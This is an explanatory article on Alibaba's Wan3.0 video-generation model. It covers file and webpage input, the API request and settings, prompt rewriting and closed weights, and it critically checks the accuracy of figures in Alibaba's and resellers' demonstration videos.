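# How Alibaba's Wan3.0 makes video from slides, spreadsheets and webpages

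## What Wan3.0 is and what it can take as input

Wan3.0 is a video-generation model from Alibaba. It produces clips of up to 30 seconds, with sound, from written instructions, pictures, recordings, existing video, office files and webpages. For example, a company can upload its planning slides for a product, describe the style it wants, and get back a short promotional video. *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 第一财经, describes a slide deck about smart glasses that becomes a brand film. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026) lists other intended uses, including lesson slides, animated charts and business reports.

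Alibaba opened Wan3.0 for public testing on 6 August 2026. *阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线* (每日经济新闻, 2026), citing Alibaba Cloud's official social media account, reported the full launch on 24 August. Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, sells access under two names, wan3.0-video and the faster wan3.0-video-prime. According to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, the company worked on instruction following, consistency from shot to shot and audio quality between the test and the launch. That list does not include accuracy with documents.

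### How a video generator works

Video generators like those Alibaba has described in the past start from random noise, like the static on an old television, and remove it step by step until a video remains. The model learns to do this from a large collection of captioned videos. During training, software adds noise to each video, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide it almost completely, and the model learns to predict how to get back to the clean video from the noisy version and the caption. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and follows the user's prompt, the written instructions for the video, in place of a caption.

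Wan2.2, which Alibaba released in July 2025, did this by flow matching, according to *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the standard form of that method, x₀ stands for pure noise, x₁ for the clean video, and t for a stage between 0 and 1. The mixture at stage t is

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The straight path from noise to video always has the same direction, x₁ − x₀. Given the mixture, the stage and the caption c, the model produces an estimate of that direction, v(x_t, t, c). Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true direction. To make a new video, software draws fresh noise and repeats one small step of size Δ until t reaches 1:

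x_{t+Δ} = x_t + Δ · v(x_t, t, c)

The prompt serves as c at every step of the calculation, so it guides the picture from the first rough shapes to the last details. The calculation usually runs on a compressed version of the video, which a decoder then expands into full frames.

Wan2.2 split the steps between two networks, one for the early steps, when noise dominates, and one for the later steps, when little noise remains. According to *Wan*, the developers' own project description, this makes the model larger without requiring more computation, because only one network runs at each step.

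### Why a file differs from a prompt or a picture

A prompt for "a red bicycle against a blue wall" refers to no particular bicycle, so the video can look poor or show a green wall, but it can't misrepresent a real bicycle. Reference material, meaning an image, clip or sound recording that the output should resemble, sets a stricter standard because it fixes how a person or product looks. The user can still judge the likeness by eye.

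A file contains facts that the video could get wrong. If a spreadsheet puts June sales at 847 units and the video shows 874, the chart may still be sharp and the narrator may sound sure, and a viewer who has never opened the spreadsheet has no way to notice. The basic training method does little to prevent this, because it adds up errors over a whole clip and two swapped digits change only a small patch of a few frames. Learning to remove noise does not by itself ensure that the video shows the right number, but a developer can add training that targets text and figures, and Alibaba may well have done so for Wan3.0.

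Long files pose a further difficulty. *Mixture of Video Experts* reports that Wan2.2, Wan3.0's 2025 predecessor, accepted at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a few hundred words of text. Wan3.0 accepts files of up to 50 pages. Either it can take in far more text than Wan2.2, or an earlier stage selects and condenses the part of the file that reaches the video generator. In the second case, errors can enter both in condensing the file and in generating the video.

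Source fidelity is the degree to which the facts, figures and product details in a video match those in the file or webpage. It is separate from picture quality, and also from obedience to the prompt: a clip can follow every instruction about colour and camera movement and still show the wrong price. Nor does it require completeness. At 2.5 words a second, the speaking pace in one of Alibaba's sample prompts, a narrator gets through 75 words in half a minute. A clip made from a long report has to leave out nearly everything, and it can still have high source fidelity if what remains is correct. (A clip that keeps the good quarter and drops the bad one would pass that test and mislead people anyway, so the choice of facts deserves its own look.)

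### What the model accepts, and what changed from Wan2.7

Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Wan3.0 Video Generation*, describes a single model that handles every kind of job. The job depends on how the user labels each attached item and words the prompt. With no attachment, the model works from text alone. If the user labels a picture as the first frame, the clip opens with it, and if a second picture is labelled as the last frame, the model fills in the motion between them. If the user attaches a clip and includes a word such as "replace" or "extend" in the prompt, the model edits or lengthens that clip.

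Reference images, video clips and audio recordings can set a character's face, a camera movement or a voice. Users can also supply content through a file or the address of a public webpage, but not both in the same request. The accepted file formats include Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and Markdown (a plain-text format). Morphic's *Wan 3.0*, a page from a company that offers the model to its customers, also lists plain text files and Apple's Keynote, Pages and Numbers.

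Users can combine a file with reference material, but not with a fixed first or last frame. For example, a company could send slides for the facts and a photograph to show what the product looks like. This matters when judging the video, because the product's shape may be correct only because of the photograph, not the slides.

Wan2.7-Video, the previous version, came out in April 2026 as four separate models, one each for text, images, reference material and editing. Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026) gives its clip length as 2 to 15 seconds. Atlas Cloud, another company that sells access to video models, lists a maximum of 10 seconds for clips with reference material and a limit of five references, compared with 20 for Wan3.0. The new model also has a 480p setting, which is lower than Wan2.7's 720p and 1080p.

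The longer clip can fit more of a document's content. Alibaba Cloud's guide suggests shots of four to six seconds, which allows five to seven shots in 30 seconds but only two or three in 15. A product introduction with an opening, a few features and a closing logo barely fits in 15 seconds.

Earlier Wan models already had sound. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan text-to-video API reference*, from January 2026, lists automatic dubbing for Wan2.5 and Wan2.6, and Wan2.7 had synchronised audio too. Wan3.0 also generates dialogue, music and sound effects together with the picture. Its main new feature is that it accepts files and webpages as input.

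| Version | Release | Longest clip from text | Sound | Files and webpages | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 2025 | 5 seconds | No | No | Yes |
| Wan2.2 | July 2025 | 5 seconds | No | No | Yes |
| Wan2.5 | 2025 | 10 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| Wan2.6 | December 2025 | 15 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| Wan2.7 | April 2026 | 15 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| Wan3.0 | August 2026 | 30 seconds | Yes | Yes | No |

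No successor to Wan3.0 had surfaced by early December 2026. In mid-November, *Video generation and editing*, Alibaba Cloud's catalogue of video models, listed nothing newer in the Wan line. The catalogue's first recommendation for ordinary clips of up to 15 seconds is HappyHorse 1.1, a separate family of models, and for copying an effect or a camera movement it is still Wan2.7. The catalogue mentions file and webpage input only for Wan3.0.

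Access to document input also depends on the seller. Morphic presents video from documents as the model's main feature, but the versions on its platform take text, a single image, or a first and last frame.

### A paid service with closed weights

Wan3.0 runs on Alibaba's servers, and customers pay per second of video. They cannot download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Access to the weights would let outsiders run the model on their own machines, modify it, and study how it turns input into output.

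Alibaba released the weights of Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification. AI Central, a newsletter, counts more than 30 million downloads for the two. European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* records that Wan2.2's weights are available but finds no explicit description of its training data. Alibaba then offered Wan2.5 only as a service, and did not release its weights even after more than 100 developers backed a public request for them. The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn* confirms that Wan3.0's weights are closed and that Wan2.2 was the last open flagship.

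On 20 August 2026, Atlas Cloud checked the Wan team's 33 public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. The highest version number was 2.2. Atlas Cloud has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the check, and Morphic's page gives the same account. The Wan team has kept some specialised work open, including Wan-AI's *Wan-Animate-2*, a character animation model with downloadable weights. Atlas Cloud found that its repositories date from 6 August, the day the public test of Wan3.0 began. They are named Wan2.2-Animate-2, which could mislead readers about their age.

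Several websites nonetheless advertise an open Wan3.0. Flowith (2026), a company with its own AI product, wrote in March, almost five months before Alibaba let the public try the model, that it was available under Apache 2.0 and that users could download the weights. It also reported that Wan3.0 had matched or beaten OpenAI's Sora 2 in tests of how well each followed a prompt. TheJoAI's *Wan 3.0 AI Video Generator* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI tools, calls the model open-source and gives its launch date as 1 May. But there is nothing to install, so a company cannot run Wan3.0 on its own computers to keep slides confidential.

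### What Alibaba has published about the design

Alibaba Cloud's guide explains which inputs the model takes, how to label them and which settings a request may contain. It doesn't describe the architecture or training data, or give the number of parameters (the values that make up the model's weights). For documents, it states only that the system parses the content of the file or page and generates a video from it. 第一财经 credits the feature to strong prompt engineering and instruction following, with the prompt directing the inputs. These accounts describe what the product does for a user, but not whether the model receives a spreadsheet as text, as pictures of its pages, or as a summary written by another model.

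Others have guessed at Wan3.0's design. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, an outsider's analysis from 29 July 2026, draws on the Wan team's other projects. It concludes that if Wan3.0 generated sound with its pictures, it would build on the design of WanSong, which handles audio natively. Wan3.0 does generate sound that way, but so did earlier versions, and Alibaba has not confirmed any link to WanSong's design. TheJoAI's entry names two components, a diffusion transformer (a network that removes noise) and a 3D VAE (a network that compresses video and expands it again). Both are common in this field and the guess may be right, but the entry gets the licence and the launch date wrong. Morphic advises readers to treat tables that list 60 billion parameters as fabricated until Alibaba publishes a model card, a developer's description of a model's design and limits.

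Wan2.2's two networks and flow matching are therefore part of the Wan line's history. They are one way an Alibaba model has turned words into video, but Wan2.2 had no file input.

Without the weights or a technical description, nobody outside Alibaba can trace how Wan3.0 turns a sales figure in a spreadsheet into part of a video. Outsiders can only supply a file and compare it with the result. A match doesn't prove that the model used the file, because a product's name and price may appear in the video only because the user typed them into the prompt. Tests therefore have to check both whether Wan3.0 uses the file's content and whether it gets that content right.

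## How a file or webpage is submitted and turned into video

Suppose a company has a 20-slide deck about a new desk lamp and wants a 30-second video from it. A program at the company sends one request to Alibaba Cloud through Wan3.0's API (its interface for other programs), waits a few minutes and receives a link to the finished video. Alibaba Cloud's Chinese-language API reference, *万相3.0-视频生成API参考*, describes each step.

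### From request to download

A request names the model, lists the inputs and fixes the settings. For the lamp it could look like this, with descriptions in place of the web addresses:

```json
{
  "model": "wan3.0-video",
  "input": {
    "prompt": "A calm 30-second film about the lamp in the deck...",
    "media": [
      {"type": "file", "url": "(address of lamp.pptx)"},
      {"type": "reference_image", "url": "(address of lamp.jpg)"}
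    ]
  },
  "parameters": {
    "resolution": "1080P",
    "ratio": "16:9",
    "duration": 30,
    "prompt_extend": true
  }
}
```

The label "file" marks the deck as a document input. The company first has to put the deck at a public or temporary web address, because the reference gives a way to include pictures in the request itself but not documents. For a webpage, the company would write "link" instead and give the page's address.

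The prompt can run to 20,000 characters, and the service cuts off anything beyond that. A request needs either a prompt or an attached item, so the company could even send the deck with no instructions at all. The main settings all have default values:

| Setting | Choices | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 480P, 720P, 1080P | 1080P |
| Shape (width to height) | 16:9, 4:3, 1:1, 3:4, 9:16, adaptive | Adaptive (the model picks a shape that suits the inputs) |
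| Length | 2 to 30 seconds, or automatic | 5 seconds |
| Sound | On, off | On |
| Prompt rewriting | On, off | On |

If the user doesn't set a length, the video is five seconds long, even for a whole slide deck. If the user enters −1, the model chooses a length based on the prompt and the attached material. A length written in the prompt is separate from this setting, and the video may not match it. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Document to Video* reports a measured length of 23.04 seconds for one of Alibaba's demonstration videos, although its prompt specified 22.

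A reference clip also reduces how long the new video can be, because input and output video together can't exceed 30 seconds. If the company attached a 10-second clip to show the camera movement it wants, the new video could last at most 20 seconds.

The server returns a task number and puts the job in a queue. The company's program then has to check for the result, which Alibaba Cloud suggests doing about every 15 seconds. The job's status changes from "pending" to "running", and then to "succeeded" or "failed". Alibaba says the wait is usually one to five minutes, but in the sample response in its reference, dated the first day of the public test, a five-second clip took almost 12 minutes. Programmers who use Alibaba's Python library can handle the waiting with a single command.

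A successful result includes a link to the video. The link and the task number expire after 24 hours, so the program should save the video straight away.

### Which files and pages the service accepts

The service accepts twelve file formats:

- Word (docx, doc), Excel (xlsx, xls) and PowerPoint (pptx, ppt)
- Apple's Pages, Numbers and Keynote (pages, numbers, key)
- PDF, plain text (txt) and Markdown (md)

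Each request can include one file or one link, but not both. A file can be up to 100 MB and 50 pages, but the page check covers only PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Keynote and Pages files. It leaves out spreadsheets, plain text and Markdown, presumably because they have no fixed pages.

The service can accept a very large workbook as long as it stays under 100 MB, but it may not use all of it. Alibaba shortens an overlong prompt instead of refusing it, and its documentation doesn't rule out doing the same to a long spreadsheet or text file. Someone who needs figures from one sheet would be safer sending only that sheet.

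A webpage has to be public and readable without logging in. *Document and web inputs with Wan 3.0*, a guide from Runware, which resells access to the model, says that paywalls and restrictions on who can connect also prevent the model from reading a page. For content behind a login, Runware suggests downloading it and sending it as a file.

A request can combine a file or link with up to ten reference images, five video clips and five sound recordings. The clips can last up to 15 seconds in total, and so can the recordings. A request that contains a file or link can't also specify the first or last frame.

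Resellers' guides differ from Alibaba's on several points. Runware leaves PDF and plain text out of its list of formats. EvoLink's *Wan3.0 Complete Parameter Guide* and Scenario's *Wan 3.0: The Essentials* (2026) both give the default resolution as 720p, and Scenario's also limits prompts to 5,000 characters. These details may be correct for those companies' customers, but they don't apply to people who use Alibaba's API directly. Alibaba's English guide omits the three Apple formats that the Chinese reference includes.

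### How prompt rewriting works

A large language model rewrites the prompt before the video generator uses it, unless the user turns this off. According to Alibaba Cloud, rewriting clearly improves results from short prompts but takes extra time. A prompt such as "a video about our lamp" doesn't specify the setting, camera work or sound, and the rewritten prompt can add them.

Rewriting the prompt could introduce errors when a document is attached. Alibaba doesn't say whether the language model sees the file. If it does, it may add facts from the deck to the prompt. If it doesn't, it could add false details, such as a brass base that the real lamp doesn't have. The lamp company would have trouble finding out what was added, because the result includes the original prompt but not the rewritten one.

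Users can also improve a prompt in an AI chat before sending it to Wan3.0, using wan3-pe, a set of instructions that Alibaba Cloud offers for download. They type a rough prompt, get a fuller version back, and can correct it. Someone worried about invented details could do this and then switch off the automatic rewriting.

Resellers describe another switch, called "thinking". Runware requires it whenever a request includes a document or webpage, according to its parameter page for Wan3.0. Scenario turns it on automatically in those cases, and its help page describes it as letting the model reason about the request before generating. *Meet Wan 3.0*, Chebel's launch post for Scenario, gives a similar account but wrongly calls the model open-weight.

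Alibaba's API reference lists no "thinking" switch. "Thinking" may be the resellers' name for prompt rewriting, since both are described as giving better results but taking longer, and neither reseller lists a separate switch for rewriting. However, Alibaba leaves rewriting on unless the user turns it off, while the resellers leave thinking off unless a file or link requires it. Thinking could also be a separate, undocumented stage in Alibaba's own API.

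In either case, the resellers' rule suggests that a document needs some processing before the video generator starts, but it is weak evidence about what that processing does. Scenario says on its help page that it had not tested document or link input.

### What happens to the file is mostly undocumented

Alibaba's Chinese reference describes the reading step only as the model automatically understanding the file's content. This adds almost nothing to the English guide's brief remark about parsing.

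The service could read the lamp deck in several ways:

- Software could extract the text. A price of €89 would arrive as exact characters, but photographs, logos and charts saved as pictures would be lost.
- A model could look at an image of each slide. It could then take in charts and layout, though it might misread small print.
- The service could pass the deck's pictures to the video generator as reference images. The lamp in the video would then have a better chance of looking like the real one.

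Wan3.0 may well combine these. Runware's guide comes closest to a direct statement. It says the model reads "text and structure" from webpages and doesn't mention pictures. But Runware is a reseller and gives no source, so it may only be describing what its staff saw in the results.

An outside test cited by Atlas Cloud is also consistent with the generator receiving the text but not the pictures. The tester submitted an eight-page deck about smart glasses. Several figures came out correctly in the video, but the frames of the glasses changed shape from shot to shot. However, the generator might have received the pictures and followed them badly, as video models often struggle to keep an object the same between shots.

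A more careful test could distinguish between these explanations. Someone could put one invented word in a slide's text, a second inside a picture and a third in the speaker notes, leave all three out of the prompt, and ask several times for a video that shows every unusual word in the deck. If only the first word appeared each time, the service would probably be relying on extracted text. The speaker notes also matter because presenters often write things there that they don't want an audience to see, and Alibaba's guides don't state whether the service reads them.

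A spreadsheet cell may store 0.4567 but display 46%, and a workbook may contain hidden sheets or old figures. A person looking at the screen sees only the displayed values, but software that opens the file can read everything in it. Alibaba's guides don't specify whether the model uses only what is displayed or the file's full contents.

Atlas Cloud describes a similar process that uses separate models instead of Wan3.0. A language model reads the source text and writes a script for each shot, with every number written out exactly. An image model then draws the opening frame, including its text, and Wan2.7 animates it. This takes more work, but the user can read the script and check the frame before paying for the video. If a number is wrong in the finished video, the user can see which step caused the error. Wan3.0 may go through similar stages internally, but it returns only the final video.

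### Showing a real product

How the service handles pictures matters most when the video has to show something real, such as a product. A slide deck might describe a lamp as black, 40 centimetres tall and fitted with a jointed arm, but thousands of different lamps fit that description. If the video generator never receives the deck's photographs, it has to fill in the rest of the lamp's appearance, and the video could give the right price and height but show a lamp that nobody sells.

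It is safer to attach photographs of the lamp as reference images, even if they are already in the deck. Morphic's *Wan 3.0 guide* recommends a few clean, well-lit images over many cluttered ones, and separate pictures of each angle instead of a collage. It also advises stating in the prompt what each image is for. The prompt can refer to the images as "Image 1" and "Image 2".

The same goes for a logo, but the API doesn't support PNG pictures with transparency. Logos often use this format, so the company may have to save its logo on a solid background first.

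Reference images guide the model but don't guarantee an exact copy. A fixed first frame gives stricter control, because the video must open with that exact picture, but it can't be combined with a file or link. A company that needs both a fixed first frame and the facts from a slide deck could type those facts into the prompt instead of attaching the deck. At about six characters a word, including the space, a 20,000-character prompt holds around 3,300 English words, which is more than many slide decks contain.

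### Fitting 50 pages into 30 seconds

The service accepts files of up to 50 pages and makes videos of up to 30 seconds. A 50-page file therefore gets at most 0.6 seconds per page, which is too little time to read one.

The table below applies Alibaba Cloud's suggested shot length (four to six seconds) and sample speaking pace (2.5 words a second) to videos of different lengths.

| Length of video | Shots | Spoken words | Time per page for a 50-page file |
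|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (default) | 1 | 12 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 1 to 2 | 25 | 0.2 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 2 to 3 | 37 | 0.3 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 5 to 7 | 75 | 0.6 seconds |

A 50-page report with 300 words a page has 15,000 words, so a 75-word narration would have one word for every 200 in the report. The lamp deck, with 40 words a slide, has only 800 words, and the narration would still be less than a tenth as long. On-screen text and pictures can add some information, but viewers need time to take those in too.

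At one shot per slide, the video can fit at most seven slides. With a 20-slide deck, Wan3.0 has to merge or drop most of them. Atlas Cloud concludes from Alibaba's demonstrations and the smart-glasses test that Wan3.0 uses the document as material for a new film, much as a trailer draws on a longer one, rather than going through the slides in order.

Much of the task is therefore choosing what to leave out. If the prompt doesn't specify which facts to use, the system selects them, and it could drop a warning that the lamp isn't suitable for bathrooms. The result doesn't include the reasons for the selection or a list of what was left out.

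### What to write in the prompt

Guides from resellers and other companies agree that the file or webpage supplies the content, while the prompt sets the framing, camera work and sound. Picsart, a design-software company, adds that the prompt for a document should specify which parts to use and in what order.

Runware suggests naming three or four specific points and reports that this works more consistently than asking for a summary of the whole page. It doesn't publish a comparison to support this, but the advice makes sense given how little fits into the video. With three or four points in 30 seconds, each gets roughly eight to ten seconds, enough for one or two shots and about 20 spoken words. For the lamp, the company might ask for the design, brightness, guarantee and price, in that order.

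Users can specify a fact by saying where it appears, as in "show the price from the last slide", or by writing it out, as in "show the text €89". Atlas Cloud recommends writing out every number in quotation marks, so that the model only has to copy it. This is probably the more reliable way to get the right number on the screen.

Putting figures in the prompt also makes the file less important and allows typing mistakes. Alibaba's guides don't explain what happens when the prompt and the file disagree. If the deck gives a price of €89 and the prompt €98, the video could show either. For a monthly report, somebody would have to update the figures in the prompt every time, which takes away much of the convenience of attaching a spreadsheet.

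A reasonable compromise is to write out the few numbers that must be right and let the file supply the background. The company then knows which figures to check in the video.

### Preparing the source

Runware recommends files with clear headings, bullet points and numbered steps, because the model uses these to organise the video. According to its guide, long unbroken text gives the model less structure to use. Morphic also recommends clean, well-organised material. Both companies sell access to the model and present this advice as tips, without test results. The advice is easy to follow, though, and clear headings also make it easier for a person to compare the file with the finished video.

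Runware also suggests cutting a long document down to the parts that matter. With fewer facts to choose from, the system is less likely to use an outdated figure from an appendix. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how the service treats pictures, so it also makes sense to repeat important information from charts and images as ordinary text. If the lamp's brightness appears only in a picture, the model may miss it.

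The choice between a file and a webpage depends mainly on which version of the content the video should reflect. A company that sends a file knows exactly what it sent, whereas with a link, the service reads whatever is on the page at the time of the request. Runware recommends links for videos that should match a live page, such as a product page with changing prices, and notes that a program could make a new video from the same link whenever the page changes.

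Unlike a prepared file, a shop's page for the lamp may include menus, customer reviews, prices for other lamps and a cookie notice. Alibaba's guides don't explain how the service separates these from the main content. A prompt that names the product and the facts to show should help. A company that needs to use both a file and a webpage has to copy the content of one into the other or make two videos and join them.

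Saving a copy of the page when submitting a link makes it possible to check the video later. If a shop lowers a price the next day, a video that correctly showed the old price will look wrong, but the saved copy will show that the model didn't make a mistake.

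## What the published demonstrations show

Alibaba Cloud's developer guide has three examples of videos made from a file or webpage, each with its prompt. A slide deck about smart glasses becomes an advertisement, a workbook of online sales becomes a film of animated charts, and an encyclopedia page about the poet Wang Wei becomes a cartoon for first-graders. Some of the prompts rely on the source far more than others do.

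| Example | Source | What the prompt supplies | What it leaves to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-glasses advertisement | PowerPoint deck | Look, camera work, order of scenes, music | Specifications, logo, slogan |
| Sales film | Excel workbook | Every figure, chart and line of narration | Nothing the film needs |
| Wang Wei cartoon | Webpage | The poet's name, a title, the audience | All facts about his life and work |

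A correct detail in a video isn't good evidence that Wan3.0 used the source if the model could easily have got the detail elsewhere, such as from the prompt or its training.

### The smart-glasses advertisement

The deck, glass.pptx, comes with a long description of a sleek advertisement in black, silver-grey and ice blue. The glasses emerge from darkness, and the camera glides past the lenses, nose pads, hinges and temples (the arms that rest on the ears). The glasses then rotate in the air while simple graphics show their main specifications. The parts come together, a young model wears the finished glasses indoors and in the city, and the film ends with the brand's logo and slogan.

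The prompt doesn't include specifications, the brand name or the slogan, so Wan3.0 has to find them in the deck, make them up or leave them out. This makes the advertisement a fair test of whether the model uses a file. Alibaba Cloud's sample code includes the deck's web address, so readers can check the video against it.

A slogan from the slides would be strong evidence that the model had read them, because it would have almost no chance of guessing the exact words. A believable weight would be much weaker evidence, since a model could guess one without opening the slides. Showing metal and composite materials would be slightly weaker evidence still, because the prompt mentions them. 第一财经's report of a smart-glasses film doesn't compare the film with the slides.

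The sample code will probably produce a shortened version of the video. It sets the length to 10 seconds, enough for about two shots of the length Alibaba Cloud suggests, but the prompt describes at least six scenes. If the specifications are missing from that video, the cause may be the short length rather than a failure to read the deck. The Java version sends only the prompt's first sentence, which covers style and colours. If the deck's slogan still appeared in that video, it could only plausibly have come from the file.

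### The sales workbook

The workbook contains half a year of GMV (gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold) for a business that sells online in three markets. The prompt runs to about a thousand words and describes a 22-second film in four segments:

1. A title, the total for January, the total for June and a coral label with the overall growth.
2. A line chart of all three markets, with a value at every monthly point.
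3. A bar chart of North America's six months, its five monthly growth rates and its overall growth.
4. A ring chart of each market's share, with the half-year total in the middle.

The prompt also contains the full narration, the music and the sound effects, including a bell when an important figure appears. For nearly every figure, it gives the cell and the value, such as "G5=$1,260". The table below lists those values. The prompt doesn't include the monthly totals from February to May, so the totals in the table are sums of the figures above them.

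| Market | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | 580 | 640 | 750 | 880 | 1,050 | 1,280 | 5,180 |
| North America | 420 | 480 | 560 | 680 | 860 | 1,260 | 4,260 |
| Europe | 580 | 610 | 680 | 750 | 830 | 920 | 4,370 |
| Total | 1,580 | 1,730 | 1,990 | 2,310 | 2,740 | 3,460 | 13,810 |

Apart from the title and the chart's scale, the film is supposed to show 34 figures: three in the first segment, 18 in the second, 12 in the third and one in the last. All 34 are in the prompt, so Wan3.0 would have them even without the workbook. It only has to choose the numbers along the line chart's vertical axis.

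### Errors in the spreadsheet prompt

Most of the arithmetic is right. The rows and columns add up, and the five monthly growth rates for North America are correct to one decimal place. So is that market's overall growth:

(1,260 − 420) / 420 = 2.00, or +200%

The growth of the total is wrong. Monthly sales rose from 1,580 to 3,460, which gives

(3,460 − 1,580) / 1,580 = 1.19, or +119%

but the prompt asks for a label of +45.7% and describes it as overall growth for the half-year. January's total is 45.7% of June's (1,580 / 3,460 = 0.457), so somebody probably divided the two numbers the wrong way round and added a plus sign. Even without the exact answer, the label can't be right. Europe grew most slowly, by 59%, and a total can't grow more slowly than every one of its parts.

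The prompt attributes the +45.7% to cell H8, so the mistake may come from the workbook. In that case, a video with this label would have high source fidelity but the wrong growth rate, and comparing it with the workbook wouldn't reveal the error.

The prompt also mixes up units. The screen should show $1,580 for January while the narrator says 15.8 million dollars, 10,000 times as much. The workbook's figures are probably in units of ten thousand dollars, as is common in Chinese business. If so, 1,580 means $15.8 million and 13,810 means $138.1 million, which matches the narration and the last figure in the film. But the prompt puts a dollar sign in front of the bare number, and the line chart's labels may contain no other text. The 18 labels on that chart would add up to $13,810, but a few seconds later the film would give the total as $138.1M.

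There are smaller problems too:

- The narration has 59 words. At the requested 2.5 words a second it takes 23.6 seconds, which is longer than the film, and the prompt also asks for a second of silence at the end.
- All three lines are supposed to start "from the same Jan position". This may only mean the same place along the bottom of the chart. Taken literally, it would put North America's 420 at the same height as the other two markets' 580.
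- The prompt refers to three reference images for the style of the charts, but the guide lists only the workbook as an input. Someone who repeats the example as printed may therefore get a different result.

The line chart would be awkward to label even for a human designer. Southeast Asia and Europe have the same value in January, and Southeast Asia and North America are almost level in June, so labels directly above the points would overlap.

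These faults make the example a poor test of accuracy, because a video that follows the prompt perfectly will contain a wrong growth rate and contradictory amounts.

### Atlas Cloud's reading of the finished film

Atlas Cloud took the spreadsheet film from Alibaba's handbook for creators and examined 12 evenly spaced frames. The opening figures matched the prompt, but many of the later ones didn't.

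| Part of the film | Prompt | Atlas Cloud's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | $1,580, $3,460, +45.7% | The same |
| Line chart, market names | Southeast Asia, North America, Europe | "Southeasta North America", then "North America" again |
| Line chart, vertical axis | No numbers specified | 30, 60, 70 |
| Line chart, values | $420 to $1,280 | $330, $335, $3,970 and $3,880 along one line |
| Bar chart | Six bars, $420 to $1,260 | Four bars: $1750, $1,580, $2,350, $2,580 |
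| Ring chart, centre | $138.1M | "$89,7M" |

Atlas Cloud's own readings contradict its conclusion that the values are preserved and only the drawing of the charts fails. The comma in "$89,7M" is a punctuation error, but 89.7 million in place of 138.1 million is a wrong value, and so are the four bars. Atlas Cloud had a reason to look for faults, because it was promoting other companies' models as an alternative when it published the analysis. However, the film is public, so others can check the frames.

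One possible explanation is that the film came from a different version of the prompt, since the handbook and the developer guide are separate publications. But the opening figures and the requested length of 22 seconds are the same in both, so the rest of the prompt is less likely to differ much.

If the prompts do match, the errors can't come from a failure to read the workbook, because the prompt contained the correct numbers. Wan3.0 drew three large figures correctly but made mistakes when a chart needed up to 18 small ones. One film can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that writing numbers into the prompt isn't enough when many of them have to appear on screen.

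Atlas Cloud also describes the opening numbers as right, including the +45.7%. It traced them to spreadsheet cells, and they do match, but it didn't notice that the growth rate was impossible and used the same label in a remake of the film. An ordinary viewer is even less likely to notice, because the label appears for a few seconds with a bell sound and a confident voice.

That remake also shows why the opening figures are weak evidence that a model read the workbook. Atlas Cloud made it with its multi-model process and typed $1,580, $3,460 and +45.7% into the image model's prompt. All three figures appeared correctly in the finished clip, although no model had opened the workbook.

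### Prompts that repeat the source

The value of a correct detail as evidence depends on a comparison of two probabilities:

P(detail appears | model used the source) / P(detail appears | model did not use it)

If the prompt contains the detail, both probabilities might be 0.9. Their ratio is then 1, and seeing the detail tells us nothing about the source. For a slogan that appears only in a slide deck, they might be 0.7 and 0.001, a ratio of 700. (These numbers are illustrations, not measurements.)

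Runware's guide to document and webpage input has five examples, and their prompts already contain most of the important details. The first example turns a beef taco recipe into a 15-second cooking video. The prompt lists the ground beef and all six seasonings in the same order as the recipe, followed by the splash of water, and it also specifies the cast-iron pan. Runware nevertheless credits the recipe with supplying the ingredients, the seasonings and the order of the steps.

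In the raspberry gin and tonic example, Runware likewise says the model took the raspberries, thyme, gin, lime, St Germaine (an elderflower liqueur) and tonic from the document. But all six are in the prompt, along with the number of raspberries and the instruction to use half a lime.

Because Runware prints the recipes next to the prompts, readers can also find the places where the two differ. These would be the most useful parts of the videos to check:

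- The taco recipe starts by heating oil, which the prompt leaves out.
- It calls for a full teaspoon each of cumin and smoked paprika, while the prompt asks for small pinches.
- The drink recipe strains the mixture into the glass, which should remove most of the fruit. The prompt also asks for straining, but then wants tonic fizzing over raspberry pulp.

A video with oil in the pan would be only weak evidence that the model had used the recipe, since most cooks would add oil anyway. Runware doesn't discuss any of these differences.

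Runware's other three examples start from webpages: the Eiffel Tower's official site, NASA's page on the Apollo 11 Moon landing, and UNESCO's listing for washoku, the traditional food culture of Japan. Runware attributes the iron lattice, the Champ de Mars park and the evening light show to the Eiffel Tower page, but the prompt also mentions all three. The Apollo prompt describes the lift-off, the spacecraft in orbit and the astronaut on the ladder. The washoku prompt describes the making of the sushi almost movement by movement.

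These subjects are also very familiar. A video model was probably trained on thousands of pictures of the Eiffel Tower and would hardly need a webpage to draw it. A page about a small local museum would have been a better test.

All five prompts forbid speech and on-screen text, so the videos don't show whether Wan3.0 would reproduce a date, price, measurement or sales figure correctly. They may show that it can generate a sequence of actions in the requested order, which is useful for a cooking channel.

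Runware wrote the guide as a tutorial, and its advice to name three or four specific points in the prompt may well produce better videos. But it also makes the examples weaker evidence, because the model no longer has to find those points in the source.

### The Wang Wei cartoon

The third Alibaba example uses a prompt of only 20 words in English. The prompt is for an animated video called "Who is Wang Wei" for first-grade children, based on the poet's entry in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. It contains no dates, poems or events, so Wan3.0 has to find the facts and select those suitable for a six-year-old.

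This is better evidence than the spreadsheet film because the facts can't have come from the prompt, though they could have come from the model's training. Wang Wei, an eighth-century poet, is one of the most famous in Chinese literature. A model trained on large amounts of Chinese text could probably produce basic facts about him without opening the page, and so could the language model that rewrites prompts by default. A correct birthplace or a line from a well-known poem therefore wouldn't show that the information came from the page.

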